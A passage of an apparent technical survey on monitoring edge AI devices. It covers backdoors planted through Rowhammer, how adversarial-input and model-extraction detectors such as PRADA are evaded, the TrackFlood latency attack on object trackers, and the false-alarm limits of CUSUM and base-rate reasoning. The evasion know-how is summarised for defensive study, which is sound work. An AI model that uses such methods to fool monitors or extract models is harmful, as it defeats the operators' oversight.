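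Integrity checks are also the better choice against a careful attacker. *BridgeHammer* (2026) is one of several projects on using Rowhammer to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. The paper notes that such a model behaves normally on other inputs, so a behaviour monitor may detect nothing until the pattern appears, and perhaps not even then.

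Tolerating harmless bit flips would be harder to justify if devices could repair them with little overhead. SANAI stores error-correcting information in bits that matter little to the model, so it needs no extra memory. It kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits flipped. These tests assumed that errors hit only the protected layers, not the layers that held the repair information.

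Both approaches need new reference data after an approved model update. For integrity checks, only the checksums or hashes must be recalculated. TERMon needs new ranges, and therefore a new set of normal pictures, because a different network has different activations. To reduce this work for detectors of adversarial inputs, *GraphRectify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), adapts an existing detector to the new network. This generally worked better than training a new detector, except when there was very little data.

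### Attackers who know the detector

The TERMon tests used attacks designed to fool the network without trying to evade the monitor. An attacker who knew the monitor's eight features would probably evade it more often, judging by the record of other detectors.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and defeated all of them with attacks designed to evade the detector. Some methods failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use.

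Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose a detector reliably rejects any altered picture that would fool the model, as long as the alteration is no larger than some size. It could then be used to classify altered pictures correctly, up to half that size:

1. Take the altered picture and search all pictures within half the permitted distance for one that the detector accepts. The original is among them, so there is always at least one.
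2. Use the model's answer for the accepted picture. That picture is within the full distance of the original, so if the answer were wrong, the detector would have rejected it.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it means that a very good detector implies a very robust classifier, and researchers have struggled for years to build one. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which suggests the claims were overstated.

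Newer detectors have improved on this record but can still be fooled. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four established kinds of detector, two based on the model's outputs and two on its internal activations. The detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the adversarial pictures aimed at them. The researchers then trained a second model to resist such attacks, but it still accepted 51% to 57% of the pictures when the attacker limited the change to each pixel, and up to 96% when the attacker limited the total change. It also rejected about 5% of normal pictures, five times TERMon's rate, and the device had to run two models for every picture.

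## Counting inferences and checking the count against the hardware

An inference count is one of the simplest things a device can report about its model. It contains no information about the pictures or the answers, and one number an hour can be enough. The Canadian guidance recommends an alarm for sudden changes in the inference rate, but to interpret a change, the operator has to know what triggers the model to run.

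### What sets the normal rate

The warehouse camera runs its model ten times a second, whether or not anything is happening. A battery-powered doorbell camera may run its model only when a motion sensor fires, so its count depends on visitors, cats and swaying branches. Other devices run their models when someone sends a request. For example, a box in a garden centre might identify plant diseases from photos that customers send over the shop's wireless network. Its count might be ten times higher on a sunny Saturday in May than on a wet Tuesday in November.

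The same cause can affect these devices differently:

| Cause | Warehouse camera | Garden-centre box |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends many queries to copy the model | No change, because it accepts no outside pictures | Rises |
| Malware hijacks the processor for its own work | No change until spare capacity runs out, then falls | Usually no change |
| The image source fails | Stops, or no change if software repeats the last frame | Stops |
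| An attacker replays an old recording | No change | Follows the recording |
| Heat slows the processor | No change until an inference takes over 100 ms, then falls | Usually no change, but answers take longer |
| A busy day | No change | Rises |

The camera's inference count is very steady, but it misses many problems. The accelerator finishes each inference well before the next is due, so heat or malware could double the time each one takes without changing the count. Measuring latency would reveal both problems. Inputs crafted to slow a device can also reduce its inference rate. A replayed recording changes neither the count nor the latency. If the attacker loops it, frames will eventually repeat exactly, which almost never happens with a real sensor, so comparing frame hashes might expose the replay.

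### A fixed limit and a running total

Suppose the garden-centre box averages 40 inferences an hour and the shop is open ten hours a day. If photos arrive independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 6.3 here.

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alarm at 60 or more inferences in an hour. Chance alone produces a count that high about once in 530 hours. If someone starts copying the model and the average rises to 50 inferences an hour, each hour has a 9% chance of reaching 60, so the alarm takes about 11 hours on average to go off.

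A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects this kind of small, lasting rise sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive hours. After each hour the operator updates a running total:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the new count, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. With μ = 40 and k = 5, only the part of a count above 45 adds to the total, and lower counts reduce it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when S reaches 20. In this example the average rises to 50 at the start of hour 3:

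| Hour | Count | Count − 45 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 44 | −1 | 7 |
| 5 | 51 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 49 | 4 | 17 |
| 7 | 52 | 7 | 24 |

The alarm comes in the fifth hour after the change, although no count was close to 60.

The allowance is usually half the increase the operator wants to detect. For counts, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a more exact rule for μ + k, which here works out to (50 − 40) / ln(50/40) = 44.8, or 45 after rounding.

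Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a standard approximation for the average time to an alarm. It measures everything in standard deviations. The allowance becomes K = 5/6.3 = 0.79, and the alarm level, with a small correction, becomes b = 20/6.3 + 1.166 = 4.33. The two averages are then

time between false alarms = (e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / (2K²) ≈ 744 hours

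delay after the rise = (e^(−2Kb) + 2Kb − 1) / (2K²) ≈ 4.7 hours.

The formula assumes a bell curve, but Poisson counts are a little more likely to be unusually high. Allowing for this hardly changes the delay but shortens the time between false alarms to about 460 hours, or 46 working days. The next table compares the two rules for several averages:

| True average per hour | Fixed limit of 60 | Running total |
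|---|---|---|
| 40 (false alarms) | 530 hours | 460 hours |
| 45 | 54 hours | 17 hours |
| 50 | 11 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 70 | 1.1 hours | 1.3 hours |

The running total detects small increases much faster and a large one slightly slower, so it makes sense to use both methods. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect a gradual fall. A complete stop is easier to detect, because at 40 inferences an hour the chance that any given 15 minutes passes without one is about 1 in 22,000.

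### Groups of photos and the time of day

These figures are too optimistic if photos come in groups. Suppose an average of eight customers an hour each send five photos. The average is still 40 photos an hour, but 12 customers are now enough to reach the fixed limit, and that many arrive by chance about once every nine hours. The operator could avoid this by counting customers instead of photos, but would then miss one customer who sends hundreds.

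The right limit also depends on the time of week. If the box normally gets 90 photos an hour on Saturday afternoons and 15 on Monday mornings, a limit of 60 will produce false alarms every Saturday. On a Monday morning, someone could send 40 extra queries an hour and usually stay below it. With a separate baseline for each hour of the week, the Monday morning limit could be 30. The extra queries would then almost certainly trigger an alarm within an hour, while normal variation would trigger one only about once in 2,400 such hours.

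Separate baselines need more data. Four weeks of records contain only four Monday mornings, so each average is uncertain. If the true average were 40 for every hour, errors in the estimated averages would make the running total raise a false alarm about every 210 hours instead of every 460. Treating all weekdays alike would give 20 records for each hour and remove most of this problem, provided that counts follow a similar pattern on each weekday.

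All these figures are calculations. There appear to be no published tests of an inference-rate alarm on an edge device, although such a test may exist in the large literature on device monitoring. TERMon comes close, but Sateesan and Dushku combine flags from successive inferences without monitoring how fast the inferences arrive. Operators who follow the Canadian advice therefore have to measure detection and false-alarm rates themselves.

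### PRADA and the pattern of queries

There is much more evidence on model extraction, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that requires a minimum number of queries from a client and examines how they relate to one another. They considered both cloud services and models locked inside phones and cameras.

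The attacks they studied start with a few natural pictures and then alter them, or start with random pictures and then search for inputs where the model's answer changes. The altered pictures are often the same distance from their originals, where distance measures the total difference between pixels. PRADA looks for this regularity:

1. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query that received the same answer. It stores only queries that are far enough from the earlier ones.
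2. After 100 queries, it tests whether these distances follow a bell curve, as they roughly do for ordinary clients. The test gives a score called W, which is close to 1 for a good fit.
3. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from natural to altered pictures at query 100. A third attack sent 5,000 random pictures first, and PRADA detected it after 5,560 queries. Ordinary clients caused no false alarms.

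Detection was harder with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA again raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but produced many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of pictures of each sign while approaching it. Consecutive pictures of the same sign are very similar, so the distances no longer followed a bell curve. Frames from a fixed camera would cause the same problem.

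An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many queries as the original attack. One attack on the digit model would grow from 1,600 queries to nearly 16,000. At ten extra queries an hour, that attack would take 159 working days at the garden centre instead of 16, so a rate alarm makes this kind of evasion slower.

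### Copying with ordinary photos

Later work found that sending only natural images is a simpler way to evade PRADA. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested an attack that sends 100,000 ordinary photographs, most of them unrelated to the model's task. The copy of a traffic-sign model was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for the original. The team, which included all four of PRADA's authors, noted that PRADA was not designed to detect this attack.

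Atli and colleagues trained a separate classifier to reject pictures unrelated to the model's task. For four of the five models, it caught 93% to 99% of the attacker's pictures and wrongly rejected 1% to 7% of normal ones. For the fifth, which recognised 256 general categories, it caught 63% and wrongly rejected 44%. They concluded that no such filter works if the attacker has pictures like those of real users. At the garden centre, an attacker could get such pictures by collecting photos of diseased plants from the web.

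Giving clients only the top answer, without probabilities, makes some models harder to copy. It cut the accuracy of a copied bird classifier from 54.8% to 18.0%, but that of a copied traffic-sign model only from 92.4% to 91.6%.

More recent tests also show weaknesses in query monitoring. *DiMEx* (2026) describes an attack using realistic generated pictures that had a 61.2% success rate against PRADA. A defence that also tracked how the queries developed over time reduced this to 21.6%. For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer detectors recognised an attack that generated questions from templates, but that queries taken from a fixed collection of existing prompts were largely indistinguishable from normal use.

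If each query looks normal, the number of queries may be the best remaining evidence of an attack. At ten extra photos an hour, an attacker would need 1,000 working days to send 100,000 photos to the garden-centre box. But if the same model runs in 100 shops, the attacker could send one extra photo an hour to each and finish in 100 working days. The running total in each shop would then raise an alarm about every 190 hours instead of every 460, and staff might easily attribute the extra alarms to slightly better business.

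Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the same tactic on chat services. The simulated attackers used 50 accounts, each sending as many queries as a typical user, and monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost none of them. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. It also flagged groups that were only running a standard test of the model. When attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Attackers who increased their activity slowly also corrupted the baseline, a problem shared by the moving traffic baselines.

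### Comparing the count with power use

Measuring a device's power use from outside can reveal a false inference count, or malware that uses spare processor time for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency. Many network switches that power cameras through the data cable can report how much power each camera draws.

Suppose the warehouse camera draws 2.0 watts when its accelerator is idle and 3.5 watts when it is busy. Each inference keeps the accelerator busy for 0.04 seconds and so uses an extra 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 joules. Ten inferences a second add 0.6 watts, for an expected total of 2.6 watts.

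| Situation | Reported inferences per second | Measured power |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2.6 W |
| Malware uses all the spare accelerator time | 10 | 3.5 W |
| Malware stops the model and fakes the count | 10 | 2.0 W |
| An attacker replays an old recording | 10 | 2.6 W |

The figures are invented, and a real camera would be harder to judge. An infrared lamp that switches on at dusk could increase the camera's power draw more than the malware does. The operator would need a separate baseline for night, or a way to measure the accelerator's power alone.

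### Six workloads on a server GPU

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) propose a monitoring chip stacked on top of the AI chip, where it could read hardware counters and sensors directly. They recorded six workloads on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor (GPU), taking ten readings a second for 300 seconds.

| Workload | Reported utilisation | Mean power | Clock speed |
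|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 44.6 W | 0 to 1,755 MHz |
| Training | 99.7% | 348.9 W | 1,478 MHz |
| Inference | 0% | Under 90 W | 2,520 MHz |
| Imitation miner | 0% | 87.2 W | 2,422 MHz |
| Copying data out | 0% | 33.6 W | 210 MHz |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 237 W | 2,520 MHz |

Training and Rowhammer both keep the GPU's processing units almost fully busy (high utilisation), but Rowhammer uses a third less power because it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Data traffic separates the miner from inference, since the miner sent 41 kilobytes a second to the rest of the computer and inference sent 627. Training levelled off at 66°C after about two minutes, while the miner settled at 35°C.

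Benda and colleagues conclude that the six workloads can be told apart, but they didn't build and test a detector, so they report no detection rate or false-positive rate. Six short recordings can't show how much the readings vary between days, devices or models. The L40S is a server GPU that can draw 350 watts, far more than most cameras or gateways draw. The readings came from Nvidia's driver software, so the experiment doesn't test how well a separate chip would resist malware on the device.

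The miner result is especially doubtful. The imitation miner supposedly ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, yet its utilisation was 0% and it used a quarter of the power. Benda and colleagues attribute this to different scheduling, but they don't explain how the same calculation could leave the processing units apparently idle. They also say that no legitimate workload combines high clock speeds and raised power with zero utilisation, although their own inference workload also had a high clock speed and zero utilisation.

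The data-copying result has a similar problem. The program was supposed to copy one gigabyte from the GPU repeatedly, but the recorded traffic was only 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed a single copy would take nearly 28 minutes, more than five times as long as the recording. Either the program hardly ran or the traffic reading was wrong.

### Other tests of hardware evidence

A larger experiment gives better evidence that such readings are useful. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used similar readings from nine GPU models to distinguish training from inference and other work, including mining, with 98.2% accuracy and 3.06% false positives. However, these were mostly server GPUs. The classifier was also built to detect training, whereas the operator of a camera needs to detect anything other than the approved model.

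*ShadowScope* (2025) compares hardware-counter readings from a GPU program with a recording of the same program running normally, allowing for small differences in timing. Its monitoring circuits are estimated to add less than 0.3% to power use. The method could suit an edge device that runs one model all day, but an approved model update would require a new recording.

Darvishi proposes a design for edge devices that collects inference records and processor counters together. A processor can usually count only a few kinds of event at once, so the operator must choose them in advance. The design keeps these readings separate from readings from independent circuits, which matters if malware controls the processor.

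Malware can also limit its own activity to avoid detection. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that miners can slow down or run other tasks at the same time to disguise their effect on performance measurements. On the warehouse camera, a miner that used the accelerator only 5% of the time would add 0.075 watts, which the operator would probably miss. But it would earn only a twelfth as much as one that used all the accelerator's spare time.

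## TrackFlood: a slowdown that the detector's own timing does not show

An inference count shows that the model is running, and model latency shows how long each run takes, but neither measures the software that processes the model's outputs. TrackFlood, an attack described in September 2026, slows down that software while the model runs at its normal speed.

### Inputs that make a system late

TrackFlood is a latency attack, meaning that it uses inputs to slow a system down rather than to make its answers wrong. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends more requests than a server can handle, but a latency attack doesn't need many requests, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. A single image of normal size can make the system do far more work than usual, so limits on request rates or file sizes don't stop the attack. The answers sometimes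 stay correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy won't detect it.

Early attacks on cameras targeted the step that removes duplicate boxes. Many detectors draw several overlapping boxes around the same person, and this step, called non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the best one. NMS compares boxes in pairs, so its work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Thirty boxes make 435 pairs, while 24,000 make about 288 million.

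*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made a common detector produce about 24,000 boxes per picture on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for edge AI. The median time per picture rose from 16 to 218 milliseconds, and a test pipeline slowed from 43.5 to 4.3 pictures a second. On larger graphics processors, the same attack made the pipeline only about three to six times slower.

The tenfold slowdown may be unusual in practice. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested published attacks in realistic deployments and found "very limited negative effects". Gu and colleagues report that the attacks failed on other versions or sizes of the target model. Newer models also pass fewer boxes to NMS, at most 8,000 for YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5.

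Some recent detectors have no NMS step. They learn to give one box per object, and they compute a fixed number of candidates for every picture, so an attacker can't slow them down by adding objects.

### More work for the tracker

A detector often passes its results to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame so that the system can recognise the same person over time. Suppose the warehouse operator adds a tracker so that the guard gets an alert only when someone stays in the yard for ten seconds. For each frame, the tracker does the following:

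1. It predicts the new position of every person or vehicle that it is following. Each of these is a track.
2. It compares every track with every new detection and matches the ones that fit best.
3. It starts a new track for a detection that matches nothing, and deletes a track that has gone unmatched for too long, such as 30 frames.

With 3 tracks and 4 detections, the second step needs 12 comparisons. An altered picture that adds 36 phantom detections raises this to 120. Some phantoms then start their own tracks, and with 20 tracks the same 40 detections need 800 comparisons.

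*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on driving videos with three detectors that don't use NMS. The detector ran on the graphics processor of a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful edge computer, and the tracker ran on its ordinary processor. At 30 frames a second, the two together have 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The main attack changed each pixel's colour values by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. A stress test allowed changes of up to 32 levels.

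In every test, the detector took between 0.99 and 1.01 times as long as normal. The table shows the combined detector and tracker time as a multiple of normal, followed by the share of frames that missed the deadline.

| Detector | Tracker | Small change | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47, 0% | 6.90, 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11, 0% | 13.54, 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18, 0% | 3.10, 0% |
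| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37, 0% | 5.09, 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09, 0% | 1.90, 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11, 0% | 2.19, 78% |

The small change did little harm because this computer had time to spare. In a separate run with YOLOv10 and ByteTrack, the median tracker time rose from 2.26 to 3.60 milliseconds and the combined time rose by 24%. The detector must therefore have taken about 3.3 milliseconds, which left 29.7 milliseconds for the tracker. The tracker would have had to take 13 times as long as it originally did to use that up.

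A slower device, or one with more work to do, would have less margin. BoT-SORT, a tracker that also corrects for camera movement, missed 7% of deadlines with YOLOv10 even when the attack added only 1% to the combined time. With the small change, it missed 12%.

The attacker also has to know the detector and alter the pictures digitally before they reach it, for example through a compromised camera driver. Someone with that much access could probably just stop the model, although this would be easier to notice. Gu and colleagues haven't tested a physical version, but their survey includes attacks on other camera systems that used projected light to cause delays of several seconds.

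### Measurements beyond the model

The TrackFlood experiments don't include an alarm, so the monitoring advice here is an inference from their measurements. An alarm on detector latency would have stayed silent. On a camera with a fixed frame rate, the inference count would also look normal until the delays held up the next frame. The operator therefore needs measurements from the tracker and from the whole chain. These are the changes that Gu and colleagues measured with ByteTrack and the small change to the pictures:

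| Measurement | YOLO26 | YOLOv10 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections per frame | 6.0 → 9.1 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 22.8 → 65.4 |
| Active tracks | 2.5 → 6.1 | 2.3 → 9.1 | 7.8 → 28.8 |
| Tracker time (ms) | 2.35 → 2.93 | 2.26 → 3.60 | 3.06 → 6.80 |
| Combined time | +11% | +24% | +22% |

The number of active tracks rose the most with every detector, by a factor of 2.4 to 4. Detections per frame are almost as useful and available even on a device without a tracker. An operator could monitor either with the hourly baselines and running total used for inference counts.

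End-to-end latency, the time from picture to final result, changed less. It is still worth measuring because it determines when the guard gets the alert and includes steps that nobody thought to monitor separately. But an alarm set at the 33-millisecond deadline would have missed the small attack, so the alarm should be set closer to the normal value.

Frame rate is not a good substitute, because some systems start the detector on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the previous one. In those systems, a slower tracker delays each result but doesn't reduce the frame rate until the tracker takes longer than the detector.

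### The same readings from a crowd

A busy street can look just like an attack in these measurements. The first two rows of this table are rounded from the RT-DETR results, and the other two are invented.

| Situation | Detector (ms) | Detections per frame | Tracker (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 14 | 23 | 3 | 17 |
| Ordinary traffic, under attack | 14 | 65 | 7 | 21 |
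| Crowd after a football match | 14 | 65 | 7 | 21 |
| Ordinary traffic, overheated device | 21 | 23 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

Heat stands out because it also slows the detector and leaves the number of detections unchanged. Nothing in the table separates the crowd from the attack. A baseline for each hour of the week would account for a regular rush hour, but not for an unexpected crowd.

The types of object a model reports can help reveal an attack. One attacked street scene in the TrackFlood paper contained phantom chairs, umbrellas and a dining table, which a test on the model's answers might well detect. Phantom pedestrians would be harder to recognise, but the paper doesn't test an attack that produces them.

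Checking how well detections match existing tracks may also help. Real people usually appear close to where they were in the previous frame, while phantoms are less consistent. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured this using SlowTrack, an earlier attack that also fills the tracker with phantoms. The median share of detections that matched a track was 55% on normal video and 25% under attack.

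TrackShield combines this share with five other signals, including the number of tracks and its growth rate. It doesn't use timing, because a latency limit needs adjusting for each device and can cause false alarms when a device overheats. At the default threshold, it responded to 94.8% of attacked frames and 5.2% of normal ones. At the highest threshold tested, these rates fell to 91.2% and 0.5%. For the warehouse camera, 0.5% would still mean three false responses a minute, so the operator should wait for several consecutive responses before raising an alarm.

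TrackFlood would probably be harder to detect. The SlowTrack test had no limit on how much the pictures could change, and the average number of tracks on the same video rose from about 20 to almost 1,700. With YOLO26, TrackFlood's small change added fewer than four active tracks, about as many as a family walking past would add. The TrackShield figures also come from 400 frames of one video, the same video from which the system had learned its normal values.

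### A cap on detections

A device can limit the damage without deciding whether a frame is an attack. Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passes only the most confident detections in each frame to the tracker. The table shows the results for ByteTrack and the small change.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Normal detections kept | Combined time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
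| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 100% | 1.16 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

A cap of 10 is a bad trade for RT-DETR, because it removes 58% of the model's normal detections to avoid an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The cap would be more useful against the stress test, in which YOLOv10 produced 238 detections per frame, but the researchers tried it only with the small change.

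They also counted detections without checking which ones were correct. Some of the discarded detections may have been mistakes, but a person half hidden behind a van can also get a low confidence score. An attacker who knows about the cap could try to give the phantoms higher confidence scores than the real people. If that worked, the tracker would run on time but follow only phantoms.

A cap works only if it comes before the slow step. Limiting the number of boxes that leave NMS reduces the tracker's work but not that of NMS. A cap on new detections also doesn't limit how many tracks build up. With 10 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could accumulate about 300 tracks.

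TrackShield therefore limits both the tracks and the detections in each comparison, and deletes doubtful tracks when its alarm persists. Under the SlowTrack attack, this cut the tracker's average time from 140 to 6 milliseconds. But in a separate accuracy test, the tracker with TrackShield missed 12,047 of the 12,075 boxes it should have found, compared with 8,263 under attack without the defence. Its results were almost worthless, though Gu and colleagues argue that getting them on time still gives a fallback the chance to respond. In the warehouse, that fallback could be the motion sensor on the door.

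Recording when a cap takes effect could give another warning sign. In the same accuracy test, at least one of TrackShield's caps took effect on about 11% of normal frames and on every attacked frame. A cap that stays active for minutes would be a good reason to look at the picture.

### Training the detector to resist

In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to produce fewer phantoms. They added disturbances to the training pictures, mainly in the background, where phantoms appear most easily, and taught the model to give the right answers despite them. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second.

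Unlike a cap, this also makes the answers more accurate under attack. Under Overload, one detector's accuracy score on a collection of everyday photographs rose from 4.5 to 53.3 out of 100. But accuracy drops when there is no attack. The score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on normal pictures from the same collection, and from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving scenes, which contain many small objects. A cap doesn't reduce accuracy on frames below its limit, and an operator can change it without retraining the model.

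Wang and colleagues applied this training only to detectors that use NMS. A model that produces fewer phantoms should also give a tracker less work, but their experiments don't show whether the training would stop TrackFlood. The training also doesn't cap the number of detections, so a stronger attack could still overload the tracker.

For the warehouse camera, a generous cap is the easier precaution. If the yard has never held more than 15 people and vehicles, a cap of 40 would rarely discard a real one but would remove most of a flood of 238. Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed cap is much harder to choose for crowd counting or traffic monitoring. In those settings, a low cap discards real people and vehicles, while a high one lets many phantoms through.

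## From alarms to causes across a fleet

An alarm rule that works well on one camera can be useless on a thousand. The operator of a large fleet has to know how many alarms to expect, how many will be real, and what caused each one.

### 1,000 cameras at 15 inferences a second

Suppose a chain of shops has 1,000 cameras, each running its model 15 times a second. That is 1,296,000 inferences per camera per day, or about 1.3 billion for the fleet.

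The cameras use TERMon, which raises an alarm after two flags in three inferences. Sateesan and Dushku put the chance of an alarm from a healthy model at 3.2 in 10,000 for each window of three inferences. A new window ends with every inference, so about 415 windows a day trigger an alarm on each camera. Neighbouring windows overlap and often contain the same pair of flags. Counting each pair once leaves about 270 separate false alarms a day per camera, or one every five minutes.

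Sateesan and Dushku calculated that the stricter rule of four flags in six would raise one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences and have a 93.6% chance of detecting, within twelve inferences, the least conspicuous harmful corruption in their tests. At that rate, a single camera would raise a false alarm about once a week, and the fleet would raise 140 a day.

If one camera a month is compromised, the operator gets about 4,200 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them takes 23 hours of work a day.

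### Flags that come in runs

Even 140 a day is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that flags are independent. At 15 frames a second, neighbouring frames are 67 milliseconds apart and show almost the same picture. If a car's headlights push one of TERMon's features out of range, they will probably do the same in the next frame.

The table keeps the overall share of flagged inferences at TERMon's measured 1.03% and changes only how they cluster. The run lengths are invented.

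| How flags occur | Two of three, false alarms per camera per day | Four of six, false alarms per camera per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 270 | 0.14 |
| In runs averaging ten frames | 1,200 | 970 |
| In runs averaging one hour | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With runs of ten frames, the strict rule produces about 7,000 times as many false alarms as the independent calculation predicts. Four flags close together are rare if flags are independent, but one pair of headlights can easily cause them. Hour-long runs, perhaps from low sun on a shop window, cause fewer alarms, but the fleet still gets 250 a day. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on continuous video from the actual cameras.

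### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* why detection is so hard when attacks are rare. People tend to ignore the base rate, which is how common attacks are before anyone looks at an alarm. For example, if a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are sick.

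For intrusions, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Here I is an intrusion and A is an alarm. P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 2 in every 100,000 records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 raises that share to two thirds. If the detection rate then drops from 100% to 70%, the share is still 58%. Whether an alarm is credible therefore depends far more on false positives than on missed attacks.

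Axelsson wanted at least half of all alarms to be real. No one had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system even if half its alarms were real. Intruders can benefit from this distrust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

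The camera fleet has an even lower base rate, with one new compromise a month in 30,000 camera-days. If the detector catches 90% of compromises, at least half of its alarms will be real only if each healthy camera raises a false alarm no more than once every 91 years on average.

All the anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for the office network, although the results came from a single study. Axelsson also acknowledged that the calculation fits some attacks better than others. It treats each intrusion as one brief event, but someone using a stolen account may leave traces for days. A corrupted camera model likewise gives the detector millions of chances to detect it.

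### From the laboratory to operation

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used anomaly detection in practice when researchers kept reporting good results. They gave several reasons:

- Machine learning is better at recognising things like those it has seen before than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic.
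- Errors are expensive. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.
- An anomaly is not necessarily an attack. The detector reports that something is unusual, and the operator still has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.
- Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods.
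- Realistic test data are scarce because network traffic contains private information. Researchers often relied on old or simulated data.

They also pointed out that attackers adapt to detectors.

These reasons apply unevenly to edge AI devices. A camera's traffic varies much less than an office network's, but its pictures can vary a great deal. The semantic gap is at least as wide, since a drop in confidence could come from malware or from a spider on the lens. Test data also remains a problem, as the random splits in several of the traffic experiments show.

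### Narrow roles and persistent flags

Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow, well-defined task, which is easier when each device has a single job. A fixed list of permitted connections can then avoid statistical false alarms altogether. But a learned baseline can still raise many false alarms on single-purpose devices. The pooled baseline for 45 identical Cisco cameras flagged 1.1% of normal minutes. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would have nearly 16,000 normal minutes flagged each day.

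Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

The short TERMon rules are meant to detect a corrupted model in less than a second, but a shop can usually wait a minute, which would make false alarms much rarer across the camera fleet. In a minute, a camera makes 900 inferences. A healthy camera gets about nine flags, while the least conspicuous harmful corruption causes about 600. The operator could therefore require 300 flags in a minute before raising an alarm. If flags are independent or come in runs averaging ten frames, healthy cameras would almost never reach 300 by chance, even in a fleet of 1,000. A camera with the corrupted model would reach it after about 30 seconds.

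The minute-long rule doesn't help with hour-long runs of flags, so low sun would still cause about 250 false alarms a day. It also misses brief attacks. A burglar who crosses the picture in nine seconds appears in only 135 frames, too few to trigger the alarm even if every one is flagged.

### Two signals and a shared cause

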